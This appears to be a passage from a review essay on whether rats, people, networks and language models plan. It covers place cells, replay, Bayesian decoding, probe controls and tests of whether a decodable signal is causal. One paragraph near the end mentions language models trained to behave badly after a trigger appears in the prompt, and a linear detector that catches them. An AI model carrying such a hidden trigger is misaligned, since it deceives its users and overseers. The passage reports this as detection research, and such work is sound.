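Those two formulas may not be close to the best available. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, had a language model write hundreds of candidate formulas for the two-step task as short programs, keeping and recombining the ones that did well. They used data from an earlier experiment with 548 people and scored each formula on people whose data had not been used to develop it. The score penalises both poor predictions and extra parameters, so lower is better. A simplified model-free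 learner scored 258 and a simplified hybrid, which adds a planner, scored 255. Starting from either of these, the search found formulas that scored about 221 on average, an improvement of more than 30 points, compared with 3 points from adding the planner.

### Networks and language models on the same tests

Artificial networks make it easy to separate how an agent learned from how it chooses, and a model-free training method doesn't imply a model-free agent. In work published in 2016 and 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on many related tasks. After training, the networks' connections stayed fixed, but the networks kept adapting to new tasks through their changing activity, and their choices showed model-based signatures.

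The signatures also do not establish that the networks planned. A network that practises one family of tasks for a very long time could learn a rule like reward-as-cue, or learn to track a hidden state, and its behaviour would look much like planning.

In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz tested GPT-3 on the two-step task and reported signs of model-based learning. Binz and a larger group later made Centaur by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well in many tasks, and the group proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition.

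Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested that interpretation on the two-step task in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They gave other language models, which had no special training on human choices, retrieved information about how the task works. These models matched human behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a good match to human choices doesn't show that a model works as people do. The same reasoning applies to planning, because any system that predicts human choices accurately will reproduce the human mixture of staying and switching, however it computes its predictions.

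### A transformer that fits neither formula

With a network, researchers can check whether either formula describes the computation, not just the choices. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) did this with a small transformer trained on two tasks modelled on rodent experiments. One was an open 5-by-5 grid with a hidden reward, loosely based on a water maze. The other was a maze of forking corridors with 127 states and a reward at one dead end.

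In each new maze, the transformer received a record of another agent's moves and their results, followed by its own current position, and had to output the best next move. Fang and Rajan trained it on examples of the correct move rather than on reward. At test, every state had a new, randomly generated appearance, so the transformer had to work out the layout from the record alone.

In the grid, the transformer performed almost perfectly after a single encounter with the reward in the record. Two model-free learners, trained on the same record until they stopped improving, did worse. When the record contained only a roundabout route to the goal, the transformer took the shortest route in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices. These routes often passed through squares that did not appear in the record. Tolman would have called this a shortcut, and someone who saw only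 the choices would probably have called the network model-based.

Fang and Rajan first looked inside the agent for the stored values that a model-free learner would use. In the grid, a probe accurately decoded the value of the current square, but it decoded a quantity based on straight-line distance to the goal even more accurately. That quantity isn't the true value, because the agent can't move diagonally, so the apparent value was probably a by-product of a representation of space. In the forking maze, the probe could decode values only within two or three steps of the reward, so they couldn't guide the agent from farther away.

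An agent that plans a path when it has to move should need its memories of the states along the way. To test this, Fang and Rajan blocked the computation for the current position from drawing on those memories, one state at a time. The agent still chose correctly when its memories of intermediate states were blocked. In the grid, its choices depended on memories of states near its current position and near the goal.

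The network seems to solve the two mazes in different ways. In the grid, it uses the record to place the squares in a common space, computes the direction from its current square to the goal, and moves that way. This works in an open grid, but a wall across the direct line to the goal could make the network fail, as it could any agent that stores only the goal's direction.

In the forking maze, the correct move is usually to go back towards the entrance. The agent must choose a left or right branch only at the six states on the route from the entrance to the reward. As the network processes the record, it appears to link remembered moves into a chain, starting from the reward, and to mark each move that lies on this route. When it has to choose, it checks whether any memory of its current position is marked. If one is, it reads the correct branch from that memory, and otherwise it heads back.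 The network chose correctly when its last layer could use only marked memories of its current position, and did worse when that layer could use only unmarked ones. The marks therefore affect the network's choices, as well as being decodable by a probe.

Fang and Rajan conclude that this strategy does not fit the standard division between model-free and model-based learning, because the network stores intermediate results in its memories and looks them up later. But the case against planning is weaker for the forking maze than for the grid, because following remembered connections from the reward back to the entrance is a large part of what a planner does. Their blocking test covered only the computation for the current position, so it rules out a search at the moment of choice but not an earlier search, while the network was reading the record. They also accept that similar training may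 produce more conventional planning in other settings, and networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban are a likely example.

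## Reading a map from recorded activity

Fang and Rajan probed their transformer because they couldn't tell from its choices alone how it made them. Half a century earlier, neuroscientists had begun to look for Tolman's map in the rat's brain.

### Cells that fire by place

In *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) lowered fine electrodes into the hippocampus of 23 rats and recorded while the animals moved around a small platform. They isolated 76 units, each presumably a single neuron. Eight of these fired only or mostly when the rat was in one part of the platform and faced a particular way. The clearest example fired only if an experimenter also held the rat lightly by the shoulders, and it stopped responding when the lights went out. Neuroscientists now call such neurons place cells, and the area where a place cell fires is its place field.

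The map O'Keefe and Dostrovsky proposed would link positions as well as register them. The cells for one position, together with a signal that the rat is moving or about to move, would activate the cells for the next position. A cognitive map requires such links. Without them, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky argued, a rat could not head for a place independently of a particular route, and would have to follow rules such as turning left at the junction.

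The recordings hardly tested this part of the model. The closest evidence was a unit that fired when the rat sniffed at its own water dish. After the experimenters covered the dish, the unit still fired at the first sniff, fired less at the second, and then stopped. That suggests the rat had an expectation about the dish, but not that it had stored a layout. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel developed the theory in a 1978 book, *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*.

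### From spikes to a position

A single place cell is a poor guide to the rat's position, because when the cell is silent the rat could be anywhere outside its field. By recording a few dozen cells at once, an observer can follow the rat from moment to moment. In *Interpreting Neuronal Population Activity by Reconstruction*, Zhang, Ginzburg and colleagues (1998) compared several ways of doing this, and the most accurate used Bayes' rule.

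The observer first films the rat and counts spikes. Dividing the spikes that cell i fired at position x by the time the rat spent there gives the cell's average firing rate, fᵢ(x). The observer also notes P(x), the share of time the rat spent at x. Later, if cell i fires nᵢ spikes in a window of length τ, the probability of each position is

P(x | n) ∝ P(x) · Π fᵢ(x)^nᵢ · exp(−τ Σ fᵢ(x))

The product and the sum run over all the cells, and ∝ means that the observer rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The last factor makes a position less likely if cells that should be active there are quiet. The formula assumes that spikes occur at random around the average rate and that cells fire independently, which is only roughly true.

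Suppose there are two places. Cell 1 averages 10 spikes a second on the left and 2 on the right, and cell 2 averages 1 and 5. In half a second, cell 1 fires three times and cell 2 fires once. If the rat spends equal time in both places, the formula gives

left: 10³ × 1 × e^(−5.5) = 4.1

right: 2³ × 5 × e^(−3.5) = 1.2

so the rat is on the left with a probability of 77%.

Zhang and colleagues computed firing rates from seven minutes of a rat running on a figure-eight track, about 94 by 81 cm, and tested the decoder on the next seven. The average error fell as they added cells. With all 25, the best methods were nearly as accurate as the tracking system, which had an error of about 5 cm. Larger errors are common. *Ripple band phase precession of place cell firing during replay* reports a median error of about 13 cm on a track, with smaller errors in sessions with more cells.

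Some of this accuracy comes from the decoder. If the rat in the example spends three quarters of its time on the right, the same spikes give only a 53% probability that it is on the left, because P(x) has changed. Zhang and colleagues also made the decoder favour positions near the previous estimate, which reduced sudden jumps. This is sensible for locating the rat, but it means the decoded path reflects the observer's knowledge of how rats move as well as the spikes.

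The observer also supplies the floor plan. The decoded positions would trace a figure eight even if the cells carried no information about which places are next to each other, because the observer plotted them on a figure-eight floor plan.

### The same procedure in a network

To probe a language-model agent in a grid, researchers run it through many situations and save its activations at a chosen layer and point in the text. They label each set of activations with the agent's true position, which the simulator supplies. They then train a probe on some cases and test it on the rest. Unlike researchers who study rats, they can record every unit in the network and repeat a situation exactly.

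In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark applied linear probes to Llama 2 models as they processed the names of real places, events and people, and recovered approximate coordinates for the places and dates for the events and people. Around the same time, other researchers decoded the state of the board from a network trained on Othello moves. These results attracted attention because nobody had given the networks a map. Arghal and colleagues used the same kind of procedure to decode a map from GPT-OSS-20B, but an agent's prompt may already describe its surroundings.

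### What the prompt already contains

A network computes its activations from the prompt, so they can't contain more information about the agent's position than the prompt does. If the prompt includes the map, the activations must contain some trace of it, or the map could not affect the network's output. But the network can make the information easier or harder to extract. To measure this change, researchers need a prompt-only baseline, which is the same kind of probe trained on the prompt itself.

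Suppose the prompt gives an agent's starting square on the nine squares as (1,1) and lists its moves since then. As long as the agent never runs into an edge, its column is 1 plus the number of moves right minus the number of moves left. A linear probe that receives only these counts gets every position right, so an equally good score from the activations is no evidence that the network tracked anything. But suppose the agent tries to move left and then moves right. The first move hits the edge and has no effect, so the agent ends at (2,1), while the counts give (1,1). If a probe on the activations gets such cases right and the probe on the counts doesn't, the network has computed part of the position itself. This is close to what Li and colleagues mean by a learned model.

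Researchers can also train the probe on an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. Random weights scramble the input but may preserve much of it, so such a probe can score well above chance. Only the trained network's improvement over that score is evidence of something it learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) shows how much an architecture can contribute without training. On a measure of how similarly two models represent the same problems, trained language models averaged 0.61 and untrained ones averaged 0.86, so the trained models' score is not by itself evidence that they had learned similar things.

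### What a probe can work out for itself

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how much a probe learns by itself. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag and used it every time the word appeared. Because the tags were random, the probe had to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

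| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large nonlinear one could have learned nearly any set of tags, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units made it more selective, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably help. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0).

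A control task for a grid would give each square an arbitrary label. Suppose the activations contain nine numbers, one per square, with a 1 for the current square and zeros elsewhere. A linear probe can learn any labelling from these numbers, so it will do equally well on the real floor plan and a random one. If the activations contain only the column and the row, a linear probe can learn which squares have an edge to their right, but not most random labellings. A linear probe is therefore a good precaution, but how much it can memorise depends on how the activations encode position.

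For numerical properties such as coordinates, researchers can compare errors instead of accuracies. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does this for geographic probes by shuffling the correct answers ten times and averaging the resulting errors. A probe's score is 1 minus the ratio of its real error to this average, so a probe with half the shuffled error scores 0.5. The paper also probes for which countries share a border, which is closer to a cognitive map than coordinates are because it concerns connections between places.

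Poor selectivity doesn't prove that a property is missing from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that gets the tags by prompting the language model itself, without a separate classifier. The method scored 74% on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones, which made it the least selective in the comparison. However, a different test in the same paper had ranked it the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing useful for a random task. To learn a word's random tag, a probe has to identify the word, and the activations contain the information it needs to do so.

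With maps, researchers can prevent this kind of memorising by testing on whole mazes that weren't in the probe's training data, because a memorised floor plan doesn't help in a new maze. The probe could still be copying the layout from a description in the prompt, so researchers still need the prompt-only baseline.

### Properties that vary together

A probe for one property may be detecting another that usually accompanies it. If an agent always starts at the bottom left and heads for the top right, its distance from the goal falls as its step count rises, so a probe trained to predict distance could score well by detecting the step count. A comparison with random labels doesn't rule this out, because random labels are unrelated to both step count and distance.

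*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. It copied internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning into runs where the model had to answer directly, and trained probes to predict which copied states would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting where a state came from. To account for this, it also trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls. The average margin was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

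The equivalent for the grid is to shuffle distances only among situations with the same step count. This rules out the step count as an explanation, but not properties the researchers didn't consider.

### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists who train classifiers on brain recordings have had the same argument. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) use the term "decoder's dictum" for the claim that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They argue that the dictum is false and that decodability is a poor guide to what neural activity represents.

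One reason to agree with them is that the experimenter's classifier may respond to differences in activity that don't affect the rest of the brain. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) define representation so that activity represents information only if its function is to convey that information to other regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. By this definition, decoding a map from brain activity is not enough to show that the brain represents one.

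The decoder also determines the format of the answer. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which researchers decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. Each decimal number has exactly one binary counterpart (13 is 1101, for example), so a decoder can learn to translate even if nothing in the system uses binary. Likewise, a probe trained to label the squares of a grid will produce a grid, even if the network stores something else, such as distances to a few landmarks.

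Lesion experiments by Kosaki and colleagues also provide evidence that the hippocampus is important for a rat's ability to go to places. The rat's position can be decoded from activity in the same region. These findings don't show that the rat steers by that position signal, because a lesion also removes everything else the hippocampus does.

### Removing what the probe detects

In a network, researchers can remove a single signal and leave the rest of the layer in place. For a linear probe with weights w, they replace the activations h with

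h̃ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

If h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), then h · w is 4 and w · w is 2, so the researchers subtract 2 × (1, 1) and get (1, −1). The probe's weighted sum is now zero, as it would be for any h. The network then continues from the altered activations, and they look for changes in its output. Barez and colleagues call this amnesic probing. They warn that unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that the network ignores the information, because the network may have another copy or another way to compute the answer. Changed behaviour is also ambiguous if the removal damaged something else.

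Usama and Chang applied a version of this test to a signal that predicts whether a language model will solve a problem. They trained each probe on one model and tested it on others, where it was right 66% of the time. Removing the signal changed only 1.5% of the models' answers. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share this information but barely use it.

The 1.5% figure is weak, however, because it comes from only five problems, the ones out of 800 that all 14 models in the main group had solved. When Usama and Chang used the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, removing the signal changed 5.5% of answers on average, and between 3% and 7% depending on the model. There was also little signal to remove, since always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. And a network has no obvious need to forecast its own success in order to answer a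 question, whereas an agent in a maze can hardly choose well without information about its position. The result shows that a decodable signal can have little effect, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how often that happens with maps.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a much better probe, which separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They then split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each set of activations as a sum of a few components from a stock of 16,384. They ranked these features by how closely each matched the probe's weights, and again by how much a small change in each affected the model's answer. Only 22 features were in the top 200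 of both lists. Finally, they removed different sets of features and counted how many answers changed.

| Removed from the activations | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's entire direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features that best match the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Removing 54 features from both lists raised the figure to 27%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals had not simply broken it. In a breakdown of 800 statements, nearly all the changes were from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct.

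The first row of the table shows that the probe's direction does affect the model's answers, though the paper's title might suggest that the model ignores what the probe found. However, the probe's weights are a poor guide to which parts of that direction matter. Features that matched the probe but had little influence on the model mostly changed the probe's own output. The experiment covers one model and mainly one layer, so the size of this mismatch may well differ in other models and layers.

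Tiwari and colleagues also fitted a more ordinary truth probe by logistic regression, varying a penalty on large weights. The probe's accuracy on its training data stayed at 98% or above, but the versions with no penalty and the strongest penalty shared only about 4 of their 30 most important features. If two equally accurate probes can depend on such different features, a researcher can't identify which features the model uses by inspecting one probe.

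### What a good score establishes

Suppose a probe recovers an agent's position in new mazes from the activity of one layer, and does clearly better than the same probe on the prompt, on an untrained network and on control labels. This shows that the position is available at that layer in a form this kind of probe can extract. A low score is less informative, because the network may store the position in another form.

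Availability is still useful to know about. If position in the grid with edges becomes decodable only from the tenth layer on, the network has probably computed it by then, and researchers know where to intervene. Someone who only wants a warning of bad behavior doesn't need to know whether the model uses the signal that sets off the warning. Barez and colleagues describe language models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, and badly after that. A simple linear detector distinguished triggered cases from normal ones with a score above 0.99 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, even though its makers had built it from unrelated pairs of questions and answers.

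A probe could recover the current position from controllers A, B and C alike, so decoding it isn't enough to show planning. Better evidence would be decoding something that a planner has to work out before it moves and an agent acting from habit doesn't, such as the squares the planner will cross several steps from now.

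## Reading future paths from recorded activity

Controller A, the table of habits on the nine squares, never looks ahead, but an observer can still decode its future path. It always goes right, right, up, up, so a probe that detects its current square can also learn to output the square two moves later. A decoded future path is therefore weak evidence of planning if the agent's position and habits already determine it. Decoding a path that the agent later rejects would be stronger evidence. Controller C lists (1,2) among the squares it can reach from the start, although it never goes there. A has no record of where moving up would lead.

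Even then, the agent might represent the rejected path without using it to choose. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, separates three claims about language models that each need their own evidence:

- *Content*: the model's internal state contains information about possible future states.
- *Computation*: the model constructs or organises these futures, and doesn't merely hold stored information about them.
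- *Guidance*: the information affects the choice.

The framework draws on experiments with rats, and the same three claims are a useful way to sort that evidence.

### Looking ahead at a junction

Rats sometimes stop at a junction and turn towards one path, then the other. Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error, and have long treated it as a sign of deliberation. But a pause can have many causes. If pauses reflect planning, they should be longer before longer routes. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* reports this relation in people, but not in rats that had to find their way home through a changing maze. The rats paused where they had just found food, so eating may have hidden any effect.

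In 2007, Johnson and Redish recorded from groups of place cells as rats came to difficult choice points. For brief moments, the position decoded from the cells ran ahead of the rat, sometimes along one route and then another. These sweeps are good evidence that the cells represented places the rat had not yet reached. They also resemble a search, since they cover the alternatives in turn, but they don't show that the rat compared the routes or used the sweeps to choose.

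Later recordings make the sweeps look more routine. In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found that activity alternated constantly between two upcoming paths at 8 Hz. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation grew stronger as the rats approached the decision point but didn't appear to directly control which path they took.

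Activity that predicts the path a rat actually takes is easier to explain without planning. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that hippocampal and prefrontal activity predicted a rat's turn while the rat was still on the stem shared by the two routes. *Wandering tales* describes rats that had to alternate left and right turns and ran in a wheel between trials. Their hippocampal activity in the wheel predicted the next turn. But when a rat alternates correctly, each turn is the opposite of the last, so a memory of the last turn would predict the next one equally well. Only trials where the rat turns the wrong way can show whether the activity reflects the last turn or the next one.

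### Plans or memories

When a rat rests or pauses, its place cells sometimes fire in the same order as they would if the rat ran a path through the maze, but in a fraction of the time. Neuroscientists call this replay. It tends to occur during sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus. Replay differs physiologically from the sweeps that Johnson and Redish saw.

The best-known evidence that replay can be a plan comes from Pfeiffer and Foster (2013). Rats explored an open arena with 36 possible food locations and learned which one held the reward. When the rats were elsewhere in the arena, replay tended to depict the route they were about to take to the goal, even if they had never run it before, so replay can't be only a recording of past runs.

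Memory could also explain these paths. The rats were heading to a place where they had repeatedly found food, and a process that keeps important places in memory would produce paths there as well. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) designed a task to separate the two explanations in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*.

Four rats learned a maze with eight arms, only one of which held a large reward at any time. On each trial, a rat collected a little food at a home port, held its nose in one of two central ports for 2 to 20 seconds, and then chose an arm. After the rat had earned 4 to 15 rewards in the same arm, the reward moved without warning and the rat had to search for it. The pauses gave replay time to occur before each choice. Because the reward moved, the arm the rat was about to enter often differed from the arm where it had found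 the reward in the past.

Replaying an arm did not change how likely the rat was to enter it. Rats more often replayed the previous goal, which was the arm that had held the reward before the current one, and arms they had not visited recently. During searches, the previous goal accounted for about 20% of the arm replays before a choice, compared with the 12.5% expected if all eight arms were equally likely. Two of the four rats also replayed the arm they were about to enter slightly more often than chance. An observer who took a path to an arm, decoded just before the choice, as the rat's plan would usually have been wrong.

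Gillespie and colleagues point out that earlier evidence for memory storage often came from tasks so simple that planning may have been unnecessary. The same objection applies, less strongly, to their own task, because a trained rat can do well without simulating any route, by returning to the arm that last gave a reward and trying another when the rewards stop. The results are strong evidence that replay before a choice need not be a plan, but weaker evidence that replay never helps with planning.

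In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (Ormond, Serka and Johansen, 2023), some place cells changed where they fired as rats learned to avoid maze arms that delivered shocks. These cells took part in replay more than the cells that had stayed the same, which also suggests that replay helps to store a revised map.

### Separate signatures in people

Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, looked for both functions in one experiment with people. Participants moved between two separate "worlds". Each world had two paths of three pictures, and each path ended in a points reward that drifted over time. A trial could begin with either of two pairs of shapes, which led to the same two paths. If a path had just given many points, a person who knew this structure could choose it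 again from the other pair. A model-free learner couldn't do this, because it stores values only for the shapes it has chosen. Participants made full use of the structure.

The researchers trained classifiers to detect each picture from magnetic fields outside the head. They measured how consistently the pattern for one picture followed that of its neighbour on the path at a fixed delay. Before a choice, the patterns followed one another in forward order, about 70 milliseconds apart. This forward replay was stronger when the starting shapes had changed since the last trial in that world, which is when knowing the structure helped most. After participants saw their points, the researchers also found backward replay, with patterns about 40 milliseconds apart. Backward replay of the other world's paths was stronger when participants had visited that world less often in recent trials.

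Replay increased before a choice when planning was useful, and replay of neglected paths increased when no choice was imminent. But the increase before a choice was similar for the path participants chose and the one they rejected. Participants also made only one choice per trial, at the start, so they didn't strictly need to trace the paths picture by picture. The experiment connects the amount of replay to the need for planning, which is evidence about computation, but it doesn't show that what people replayed determined what they chose.

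This is compatible with the rat results. Gillespie and colleagues tested whether the content of replay predicts the next choice, while Wimmer and colleagues tested whether there is more replay when planning helps. A brain that retrieves all the options before choosing could replay more when planning helps, even if the content of that replay doesn't predict the choice.

Reviews have not settled on one function for hippocampal replay. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018), in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, find evidence that replay helps both to maintain memories and to make decisions, but they also find apparent inconsistencies in the data. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, adds that replay may incidentally reflect existing networks. A later review, *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, argues that the hippocampus regularly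 represents alternatives to what the animal experiences, in the past and present as well as the future. If so, a decoded future path is one of many things the hippocampus generates, and its content alone doesn't make it a plan.

### How far ahead a language model's activations reach

Researchers have decoded upcoming words, answers and story events from language models, and upcoming moves through a grid from GPT-OSS-20B. Some define planning by this kind of result. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) say that a model plans at the scale of a paragraph if information about the paragraph can be decoded before the model writes it. By this definition, controller A plans its route.

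Researchers tried to reconstruct a paragraph from a small model's activations at the paragraph break before it. Their better method scored 0.55 for similarity to the real paragraph. Text the model wrote without any context scored 0.20, and text it wrote from the real paragraph's first five tokens (words or pieces of words) scored 0.50. But a new continuation written from all the preceding text scored 0.82. The preceding text therefore predicted the paragraph better than the decoded activations did, and the experiment doesn't show that the activations contained a plan beyond what that text implied.

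*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made the missing comparison between probes on a model's activations and predictors given only the story so far. Four models wrote 500 stories each. Another model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the outside world. The probes, trained on the writing models' activations, predicted the types of at least the next four events better than a guess based on how common each type was. However, they clearly outperformed the predictors given only the story so far just for the next event.

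In a story by any writer, a quarrel makes later changes between characters more likely, so a probe can predict something about distant events even if the model has no plan for them. The probe's advantage over a text-only predictor on the next event is better evidence that the model has prepared something, though Jung and colleagues caution that a stronger text-only predictor might remove even that.

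In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. One of their 12 tasks asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. All the digits are in the prompt, so a model could compute the answer before it finished writing out its count. They trained a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations after each step. For a model trained on these tasks, the probe assigned the correct answer a probability of 0.49 to 0.51 after each of the three digits before the last, and 0.97 after the last.

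On general knowledge questions, the probe did better than chance almost from the beginning, but its early guesses were usually less accurate than the answers the model gave when told to skip the reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that these early signals reflect a rough impression of the answer rather than a plan for reaching it. They also found that early activations predicted how long the reasoning about digits would be, but this only looked like planning, because the length of that reasoning follows the length of the input. The prediction was much poorer in a task about paths in a network, where input length can't be used to predict reasoning length.

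A model may be able to plan even if only its next few steps can be decoded from its activations. A model that writes out its search, like the grid solvers that Kim and colleagues trained, may need little foresight in its activations at each step because it works out later steps in the text.

### Correct paths the model does not take

If a model plans before it writes anything, that planning is harder to explain as a search carried out in its written output. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find paths through networks of numbered nodes. Each prompt listed the connections in random order. Every network contained two correct paths from start to goal and one decoy path that shared no nodes with either. The model wrote out one correct path, and the researchers tested whether its activations before the first word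 of the answer also contained information about the other correct path.

They compressed the activations into one of a limited set of codes, did the same for the paths, and calculated the mutual information between codes A and B:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. The result is zero if the two codes are unrelated, and is larger the more one code narrows down the other. The information about the unchosen correct path was then divided by the information about the decoy.

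| Training | Four-node paths: ratio | Accuracy | Six-node paths: ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the activations distinguished the unused solution from the decoy, though much less on the longer paths. On the short paths, the activations also contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal. By contrast, when the models had to continue sentences of an artificial grammar, the information about later tokens fell to about a fifth of its initial level by the tenth token ahead.

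This is good evidence of content, and the backward pattern is some evidence of computation. But a network that marks every node on a route to the goal would also contain both solutions, and could follow either without comparing them. The ratio doesn't show whether the unused path affected the answer.

### The preregistered test in *Before the Choice*

Sion proposes four experimental contrasts to keep such possibilities apart.

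| What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|
| Changes an unchosen path while holding the choice and other features as constant as possible | The signal follows that path |
| Compares the probe with predictors that have only the prompt, the choice or the candidate answers | Those simpler predictors don't explain the signal |
| Varies how much search the task needs and measures structured changes in the activations | The changes fit a particular kind of computation |
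| Alters the representation of a future path and measures the effects | The representation contributes to the choice, if the alteration was selective |

Sion's experiments cover only the first two rows. They used Gemma-4-31B because three other models chose too poorly on simple versions of the task. Each prompt gave the rules of a small network in which action A led down one path and action B down another, with a reward at the end of each. The model answered only "A" or "B". For example, A might lead through states P, Q and R, and B through S, T and U. If the model correctly chooses A, the probe has to identify T, the second state on the rejected path, from the activations just before the answer.

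An earlier target was the last state on the rejected path. Sion dropped it after finding that it was always the state with the lowest reward in the prompt, so a program could identify it without following any path.

For each pair of tasks that differed in the rejected path, the probe had to choose correctly among the six intermediate states in both tasks. Random guessing would succeed in 1/6 × 1/6, or 0.028, of pairs. Sion fixed the method and the criterion for success in advance and opened the test data once. The probe's accuracy on 293 pairs was 0.020. A predictor that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, without tracing any paths, scored 0.195. The probe beat only one of the four baselines it needed to beat.

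The probe caused part of the failure. It represented each state by the model's basic code for its label, which doesn't depend on the prompt, and it couldn't reliably identify even the states that the prompt named. Sion replaced these codes with the activations the model produced as it read each label. The new probe got up to 69% of pairs right on development data.

Elimination could also explain the better score. Only two states, Q and T, are two steps from the start, so a probe that detects Q on the chosen path can identify T as the alternative, even if the model's decision state contains no information about the rejected path. A control that used this method got 81.8% of pairs right, more than the probe did. No score on this task could have shown that the model represented the path it rejected.

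### The repaired design

In the next version, each path forked after its first state. On the rejected path, S led to both T and V, one of which continued to a reward and the other to a dead end. The paired task swapped where T and V led but kept the same correct choice and list of states. The probe had to predict which of the two continued to the reward.

Sion put the changed rules late in the prompt, after the model had read the labels T and V, so the activations for those two labels were bit-for-bit identical in both tasks. A decoder that has only these activations and the choice must give the same answer both times, so its accuracy can't average more than 50% across the two tasks. To do better, a decoder would have to use the activations just before the answer.

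The statistics also needed correcting. The first plan counted the pairs in which both answers were right and took 25% as chance. But a decoder that always gives the two tasks different answers, assigned at random, gets both right half the time. Sion therefore scored each task separately, so that such a decoder averages 50%, which is chance for a single task.

The first attempt was inconclusive because the probe failed a sensitivity check. It identified the first state on the chosen path only 40% of the time, and the check required 80%. With more training data and a different layer, it reached 89%, and it identified which way the chosen path continued 76% of the time. For the rejected path, its accuracy was 52.1%, which a probe with no information would match or exceed about 18% of the time (p = 0.18).

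A probe that could read the chosen path didn't detect the rejected one at the same point. The 95% interval for this null result runs from 0.480 to 0.557, which makes a large advantage for this probe unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. Sion estimated that a new test with about 600 groups of related tasks would have only about a 35% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 and didn't run it, so the result remains exploratory.

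The null result doesn't show that the model never represented the rejected path. The probe read one layer, at one point in the text, with one kind of readout. When the changed rules came before the labels, its accuracy was 0.703, although the labels' activations alone did no better than chance. In that case, the decision state and the labels' activations together provided information about the rejected path, but Sion could not isolate what the decision state contributed. The null result also doesn't contradict Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who examined activations across the whole prompt in networks trained for path-finding, where the unchosen path was a correct answer.

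Even if the rejected path really were absent, the model might still be planning. It could find the largest reward in the prompt and trace the rules back from there to A or B. This is a search through a model of what each action leads to, but it doesn't require following the other path.

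## A language agent in a grid world, tested by behaviour and by decoding

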